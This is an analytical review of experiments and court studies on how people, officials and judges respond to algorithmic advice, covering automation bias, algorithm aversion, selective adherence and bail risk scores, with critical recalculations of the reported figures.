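The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it averages over everyone with access, and people consulted the chatbot on only about half of the questions. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, its wrong answers must have lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they did.

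Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people were slightly more accurate overall with it than without it, averaging about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%). But they were worse at judging how well they were doing. Their average confidence rose from 65% without the chatbot to 77% with it, about twice the increase in accuracy. An official who is too confident in a machine's answer has less reason to recheck the file or to listen when the person concerned objects.

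"Surrender" may also be too strong a word for what Shaw and Nave observed, because a person who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing gives the same wrong answer as one who copies the answer without reading. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which suggests that some of the errors came from failing to spot a bad argument. But people who said they trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, as we would expect if many of them weren't checking. In two further experiments, neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers with immediate feedback eliminated the pattern.

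### How often the machine is wrong

Experimenters decide how often the machine will be wrong, and they need many errors to measure how people respond. The aid was wrong on 12% of events in the flight simulator, the AI product on 30% of the later mammograms and the chatbot on about half of the questions. Lyell's students were told that the alerts were highly accurate, but the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. A result such as "people missed 78% of errors" therefore describes what people did when the machine was wrong, and an office also needs to know how often its own machine is wrong.

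Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, and its software fails to flag a serious problem in 1% of them. If staff missed problems at the same rates as Skitka's students, they would miss 41 of those 100 problems with the software and 3 without it, a difference of 38. If the software failed in 10% of cases, the difference would be 380. The office would have to weigh these extra misses against the problems that staff caught only because the software flagged them.

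In Skitka's experiment, the students averaged about 0.13 more correct responses per event with the aid than without it when the aid was right, and about 0.5 fewer when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it was wrong on more than about 20% of events. In Lyell's experiment, the students made 320 prescribing errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong ones, so the alerts would do more harm than good if they were wrong for more than about 40% of patients. Both calculations treat all errors as equally serious.

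They also assume that people would behave the same way however reliable the machine was, which is unlikely. Goddard cites studies in which people watched a highly reliable system less carefully, and in which lower reliability improved their performance. Staff whose software fails once in a thousand cases may therefore be worse than Skitka's students at catching a failure, although they will have far fewer to catch. Officials differ from students in other ways that could raise or lower the error rate. They have done the job for years and their mistakes may badly hurt someone, but they may also have seen the same alert several thousand times.

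## Experiments with civil servants and other professionals

Civil servants can be much less likely to follow a machine's advice than Skitka's students were, at least when they can see the evidence against it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed two groups of Dutch citizens in early 2020 and a group of Dutch civil servants in February 2021. In every survey, at least 88% of participants went against the score they saw.

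Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens make such decisions. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation, and for many participants she had the best. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

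The table gives the share of people who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. An odds ratio above 1 means people followed the algorithm more readily than they followed the consultants.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
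| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants alike, and civil servants trusted the algorithm less. Citizens may still slightly prefer algorithms, because the two citizen surveys combined are consistent with up to about 15% following the algorithm, compared with 10.5% following the consultants.

### What counts as automation bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias, which is right on their definition, since participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to an equally good human. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, instead count any switch to a machine's wrong answer as automation bias, even if a human adviser would have had the same effect. On that definition, the gap between the columns hardly matters compared with how many people followed the score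 (between 5% and 12%) and whether they were wrong to do so.

The school-board task can't show whether participants were healthily sceptical of the algorithm or averse to it, because the teachers are imaginary and nobody knows which of them would have turned out worst. Participants were told that the score was 95% accurate, but they knew nothing about the personnel officer's accuracy. Grove and Meehl would presumably say that the nine in ten who preferred the officer's impressions made the classic mistake. A participant could reply that it is unclear what "95% accurate" means for a score from 1 to 10, and that the officer had at least described the teacher's work.

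None of the three surveys included a group that received no advice. The comparison between human and algorithmic advice matters to an office that is replacing its consultants with an algorithm. But many offices introduce a score where staff previously had no advice, and they need to know how people decide without one.

Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions, unlike the participants in these surveys. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in fields such as aviation and health care have learned to trust reliable automation, whereas their participants had little experience of algorithms or had heard bad things about them. The layout of the task probably also mattered. The surveys put the written evaluation in the same table as the score, so anyone who read the table saw the conflict, whereas Skitka's students had to look away from another task to find the conflicting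 evidence. The Dutch surveys therefore show how people respond to a conflict they have noticed, but many of the errors in the laboratory came from people who never noticed one.

### The teacher with a Moroccan name

The second and third surveys also tested for selective adherence to advice that fits a stereotype. For half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname. For the rest, she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed her.

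| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, 12.3% of citizens dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on the usual two-sided test), though they had registered the direction in advance. In total, 47 people dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 35 the one with the Dutch name, about 14 more than equal rates would have produced. Nearly all of the difference arose among people who thought the advice came from consultants. Among those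 who thought it came from an algorithm, the difference was one percentage point, but the samples are too small to show that the source mattered.

The design also can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. The Moroccan name always appeared with the lowest score, and every participant saw the scores. A participant who would have dismissed El Amrani regardless of her score therefore counts as having followed the advice.

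The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials using a risk algorithm had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were sincerely reacting to the scandal, which had made them more alert to both faulty algorithms and ethnic profiling. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, which is not a significant difference. This fits the explanation, though these respondents probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

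Civil servants might instead have learned from their training to set stereotypes aside. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this, because other studies have found plenty of discrimination among trained officials. Or the civil servants may have given the answer that looked best, since a government-owned research programme had invited them to take part during a national debate about discrimination by officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that this is plausible but prefer their own explanation. The survey probably could not distinguish civil servants who had changed their minds from those who had only become more careful about their answers. Repeating it after memories of the scandal had faded would at least help to test the training explanation, because the effects of training should last.

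### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals knew each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money, so some choices were measurably better than others.

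A third of the professionals decided alone, and the others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The "fair" system used neither. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports this near the top and concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It omits how seldom the professionals followed either system. Even when two applicants' grades were as far apart as possible, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

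Ignoring the grades cost them money. The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives the average results:

| | Repaid on a loan of 100 points | Sums solved by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The generic AI's own choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |
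| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's own choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals working alone did no better than random selection. The AI systems did better, though their lead is probably larger than it would be with new applicants, because the researchers had trained them on the same 528 people. Still, their advice on these applicants was good, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one and afterwards rated the two as equally fair, which suggests that they were not rejecting advice to avoid discrimination.

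Yet the generic system still affected who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI turned it into a preference for men, most clearly among male professionals, and left Italians worse off than before. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a biased system is harmless. Its grades favour the man every time a man competes with a woman, which can shift decisions overall even if people rarely follow the system.

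### Is anyone really selective?

Gaudeul and colleagues also report that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. People can produce this pattern while giving the advice the same weight every time, so it does not prove selective adherence.

Suppose a manager working alone picks the man in 60% of pairs, and a recommendation moves him five percentage points in either direction. When the AI recommends the man, he picks the man 65% of the time. When it recommends the woman, he picks her 45% of the time, up from 40%. Both recommendations move him by the same amount, even though he seems far more willing to follow the AI when it favours men.

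In the experiment, the researchers asked the professionals beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred, and those preferences predicted their choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. The full report contradicts itself on whether the advice had more influence on like-minded people. In one passage, the generic AI's preference for Germans influenced German professionals more, while in another the change was bigger among Italians.

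In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock crime-prediction system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, so they might have acted the same way without the system. Adding an explanation did not increase their trust. The finding suggests that officers do not follow such a system blindly, but also that it would do little to help when their intuition is wrong.

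Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite stronger evidence from two American experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with and without a risk score. Participants followed the score more when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. But experiments with officials and other professionals have so far given only weak support for selective adherence, and the one survey of civil servants provides some evidence against it.

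### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They limited the public sample to people who had been to university and were 25 or younger, like nearly all the cadets. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which the researchers made right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

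The public deferred to the AI more than the cadets did. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Among trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

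The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to a tested system's answer. Fok and Weld judge reliance by who could be expected to do better, and by that standard some of what Kahn and colleagues call automation bias in the public was probably sensible. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, so skill may not be the whole explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

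Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps to explain the difference, and one result suggests that the cadets were more discriminating. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information made no real difference to the public. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited. Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, so this is another null result by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition.

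The paper also reports that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure seems far too high, because cadets who were right, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so we would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis uses 516, so it almost certainly includes the trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer.

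### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models may give officials answers to questions of law and procedure as well as risk scores, and researchers can check whether those answers are right. In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, caseworkers from nonprofit outreach organisations answered difficult multiple-choice questions like those they might get at work. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from chatbots whose accuracy the researchers varied between 53% and 100%.

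With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, the caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. Copying every suggestion would have added another 20 points or more. The caseworkers therefore relied too little on these chatbots, although the same caution would be useful with a chatbot that was right only half the time.

### What changes when the cases are real

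An official who overrules a score may have to justify the decision to a manager, and may be blamed if the person scored later harms someone, while an official who followed the score can point to it in defence. Survey participants don't face these consequences, so surveys probably understate how often officials follow advice they doubt. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on American child protection records, argues that caseworkers who are short of time default to the algorithm. Its evidence is that investigators confirmed a smaller share of reports after agencies adopted an algorithm, but this could have other causes.

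Most of these experiments also end before habits can form. A participant who makes one decision about three imaginary teachers has no chance to see the score proved right repeatedly and stop reading the evaluations. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that work well, and call for experiments in which people use the same algorithm many times.

In studies of real cases, child protection workers have not simply obeyed algorithms either. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in an American county. Teams of about five people had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In a random set of cases, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being placed in foster care, and they did so at least 73% of the time. Hospital admissions for injuries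 were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score.

The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss other things, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed. A survey that records only whether people follow a score would have missed most of this benefit. The trial also provides a little evidence against selective adherence. Teams with the score accepted low scores for black children about as readily as for other children, even though teams without it investigated black children at much higher rates than others. Only 4% of the children were black, so this result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

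Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of similar meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers ignored mid-range scores but paid attention to very high or very low ones. Caseworkers who disagreed with a score said the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history or on particular risk factors. The lowest teacher score in the Dutch surveys was 4 out of 10, which is not very alarming, and the civil servants who overruled it so easily might have hesitated to overrule a 1.

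## Bail judges with and without a risk score

Many American judges see a risk score before they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Court records show what released defendants did next. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that the judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

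By law, a judge deciding bail should predict whether the defendant will come back to court and, in most states, whether he will commit another crime in the meantime. Because the decision should not depend on whether he is guilty or what he deserves, it is unusually easy to evaluate a judge and a formula by the same standard.

### The selective labels problem

It is hard to compare judges with formulas because court records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or get arrested again. A formula would also have released 80 people, including 70 of the same ones, 9 of whom missed court or were rearrested. The judge jailed the other 10 people on the formula's list, so anywhere from none to all of them might have done the same if released. The formula's total is therefore between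 9 and 19, compared with the judge's 12, and court records aren't enough to tell which did better.

The simplest remedy is to assume that the 10 jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar files. But the judge may have jailed them for a reason missing from the file, such as a threat made in court, and then the assumption makes the formula look better than it is. Making no assumption is safer, but then we learn almost nothing. In the data from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, described below, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

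Researchers can deal with the problem better in two ways. They can use the court's rota, which assigns similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance, or they can run an experiment in which the judge sees the score in a random half of cases.

### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) set the benchmark for later work in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which made use of the rota. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

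Those judges might have known the risk and accepted it. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues looked at which additional defendants stricter judges jail. A lenient judge releases many people whom a stricter colleague would jail, so researchers can observe what happens after their release. If both judges ranked defendants well by risk, the stricter one would start by jailing the riskiest of the people the lenient one releases.

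The stricter judges' extra detentions came from all levels of predicted risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, they jailed 13 more defendants in every 100 and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 more in every 100, starting with those at highest predicted risk.

The study is better known for a larger claim, that an algorithm making every decision could have cut "crime" by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8% fewer people without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. These figures are less certain than the comparison of strict and lenient judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants. They report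 that the results held qualitatively even when they assumed that judges could see a good deal that was missing from the data.

A later analysis of 758,027 New York decisions reached a more modest conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher.

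Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's test of experts against models of themselves. They trained a second algorithm to predict how likely a judge was to release each defendant, then ranked defendants for release by that prediction. This imitation did much better than the real judges. Judges seem to have made worse predictions on the whole when something such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood led them to depart from their usual habits.

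### Judges who saw the score

The New York study compares judges with an algorithm they never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) examines judges who saw a score and could overrule it. It covers 37,855 cases from 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The judges in this city receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detaining defendants with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and releasing everyone else. The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decide from this report before a video hearing that usually lasts less than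 five minutes.

Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so it clearly influenced the judges. But they overrode it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

A judge may override an algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or only because she prefers to release more people or fewer. Angelova and colleagues separate these by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

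Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

*M*(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who misbehaved. *M*(algorithm) is the share who would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but follows its ranking, has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's ranking of defendants is worse than the algorithm's.

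The selective labels problem affects *M*(algorithm) because it covers people whom the judge jailed. Suppose one judge released everyone with a score below some cut-off. Because the rota gives her much the same mix of defendants as her colleagues, the misconduct rate in that group would give *M*(algorithm). Where no judge released the whole group, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate in the group against her release rate for it, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They did this for a series of cut-offs.

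On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Allowing for sampling error, the share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be from about 42% to 97%. The comparison also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9% of those who actually were. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have misbehaved. Judges who partly followed a valid score are unlikely to have jailed people so much safer than the ones they released. If the true figure for all defendants were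 15.7%, only one standard error higher, the people jailed would have been nearly as risky as those released.

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is more robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended their lines only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The share was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so a focus on serious crimes doesn't explain the judges' worse results. But the algorithm did not set a high standard. An estimated 13.8% of the people it recommended for release would have misbehaved, less than one percentage point below the figure for all defendants.

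### What the better judges did

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify these judges reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared a somewhat larger group who probably did better with the rest. The differences between judges seem to last. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

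The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Police work was the only background that made a detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Experience, politics and a law degree made no detectable difference.

Angelova and colleagues modeled the judges' decisions using the same facts the algorithm uses. The better judges outperformed the models of themselves and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that only the better judges gained from private information. In the lens model's terms, the better judges had a positive *C*. They had the rare ability that Meehl's broken-leg example requires, though the facts they used were perhaps less striking than a broken leg.

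The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which is very useful for predicting risk. They were easier on defendants for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though that is useful for predicting risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford to pay.

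The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually someone a different judge had released. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions brought no detectable fall in the misconduct rate of the people they released.

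The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If treatment keeps some defendants out of trouble, the low misconduct rates among these judges' defendants may be partly due to the help they received rather than to the judges' skill at predicting behaviour. That would still be a good reason to leave these judges some discretion, but it would not show that they could identify the algorithm's errors.

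### One judge in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic city study can't show whether the algorithm's advice helped judges, because all of them saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, test this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. One judge decided 1,891 first-arrest cases and saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of them.

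The PSA scores defendants on their age and eight or nine facts about their criminal record and current charge, and a further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge could either require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without a deposit. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the figures for how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations:

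| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases when the judge did not see it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so the decisions still differed in about a quarter of cases. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way. Seeing the recommendation seems to have changed some decisions about who should pay, without making the judge stricter overall.

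The trial deals with the selective labels problem through random assignment. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If 560 of the 750 get a signature bond when the judge doesn't see the score, the other 190 get cash bail they didn't need. If 580 get one when the judge sees the score, only 170 get needless cash bail. Researchers can count the 560 and the 580 because those defendants were released and behaved. They can't count the 750, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both halves, so the difference of 20 doesn't depend on knowing it.

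By this method, seeing the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy in predicting new crimes, or to either kind of error. This is not very surprising, since the score moved the judge towards agreement in only about one case in 18. The results are interim and cover around 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. The trial didn't test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. By following the PSA alone, the court would have imposed cash bail needlessly on clearly more people than the judge did. There was no clear difference in how many released people would have gone on to commit a crime.

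They describe the PSA as less accurate than the judge, but for new crimes that depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. The judge is clearly preferable only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Many people would consider the new crime worse, and at such ratios the results are inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried. The earlier version also reports that the PSA made significantly more errors overall in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. For violent crime, a higher error count is almost inevitable, because very few defendants commit a violent crime and the PSA recommends cash bail for over a third of all defendants.

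The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge, and it chose cash bail more often when it wasn't needed. Llama 3 is far behind current models and had only the short list of facts that the PSA uses, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with the whole file.

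### Why the two studies seem to clash

The algorithm did better than nine out of ten judges in one study but worse than the judge in the other. Both results can be right, because a formula may rank people well by risk and still recommend detaining too many or too few of them.

Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released, and a judge jails 20 of the 100. A formula ranks the defendants by risk better than she does. It is tested first at her release rate and then at a stricter cut-off chosen by its designers.

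| | Jailed | Jailed needlessly | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Formula at the judge's release rate | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Formula at its own cut-off | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The formula does better than the judge on the first test and worse on the second, even though it ranks defendants the same way in both. Angelova and colleagues ran the first kind of test, and Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the second. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. At that higher rate, the PSA would have produced many needless cash bails even if it ranked defendants better than the judge did. Nobody has tested the PSA at the judge's rate, so it is unknown whether its ranking was better.

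The mid-Atlantic algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, close to the 83% whom the judges released. Holding the release rate fixed therefore matters less when comparing the algorithm with the judges' average than when comparing it with individual judges, whose release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. A court that followed the algorithm's actual recommendations would probably have done better than most of its judges. The same can't be said of Dane County, partly because someone there chose a stricter cut-off.

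The studies differ in other ways that could matter as much:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Tool | Built and updated on local defendants | PSA, used in many counties |
| Harsh decision | Detention, including bail the defendant didn't pay | Any cash bail, paid or not |
| Misconduct in the main results | Missed court or new arrest | New crime |

The Wisconsin trial had only one judge, so it can't show how judges in general compare with the PSA. If skill varies there as it does in the mid-Atlantic city, this judge may be one of the better ones. The PSA may also suit Dane County less well than the mid-Atlantic city's algorithm suits that city. The city developed its algorithm on its own defendants, whereas over 40 counties use the PSA, whose weights come from a dataset of 750,000 observations (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).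 The two studies also treat paid bail differently. The mid-Atlantic study counts a defendant who pays bail and goes home as released, while the Wisconsin study counts him as having received the harsher decision.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

The choice of cut-off can change judges' decisions even when the prediction stays the same. Albright found such a case in Kentucky. Judges there could already learn whether a defendant's risk was rated "low", "moderate" or "high", based on a points table. In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, while the points table stayed the same.

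About 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but only about a third of them had avoided money bail before the law. Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare them with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the low and moderate groups, an increase of about 50%.

Part of this rise might have come from the risk rating, because the law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjustment for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the "high" cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could already see were low-risk.

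Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, because a judge who followed it could blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but also others. Some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving the reason that the law required for overriding it, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Others may have thought they should do what the legislature wanted.

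*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges are unlikely to have found the algorithm more convincing for only those few weeks, so the result supports the idea that blame affects their decisions.

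These judges may have deferred to the algorithm without trusting it. In an earlier draft, Albright (2023) found that judges differed in how far they followed Kentucky's lenient recommendations, and that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with the same scores.

### When the judge isn't trying to predict

Sentencing judges have more reasons than bail judges to depart from a score. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison.

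The scores affected sentences. Offenders who just qualified for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of the people with such a recommendation avoided jail or prison. Overall, the scores shifted punishment from low-risk to high-risk offenders without changing the total number locked up, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

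One reason is that judges were lenient with young offenders. Youth is among the strongest predictors of crime, so young people get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The scores raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been 15 points.

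Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also lenient to the young, and that Kleinberg and colleagues therefore mistook some of this leniency for poor prediction. This is plausible for New York, but it doesn't explain Angelova and colleagues' mid-Atlantic results very well. They compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' age, race, education and seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If those judges did worse only because they were lenient to the young, they should have ranked defendants of similar age as well as the algorithm did.

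Judges in Virginia may also have deferred to a risk score to protect themselves from blame. The state's separate score for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, but their sentences fell on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency they would otherwise have thought too risky.

### Over-trust, under-trust or both

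None of these courts always followed the formula's recommendation. Judges who saw it departed from it in 18% of cases in the mid-Atlantic city and in about a quarter in Dane County. In Kentucky, roughly half of the defendants who would have avoided money bail under the law still got it or stayed in jail. These figures don't prove that judges trusted the scores too little, because a judge may accept the prediction but reject the cut-off that a legislature or designer attached to it.

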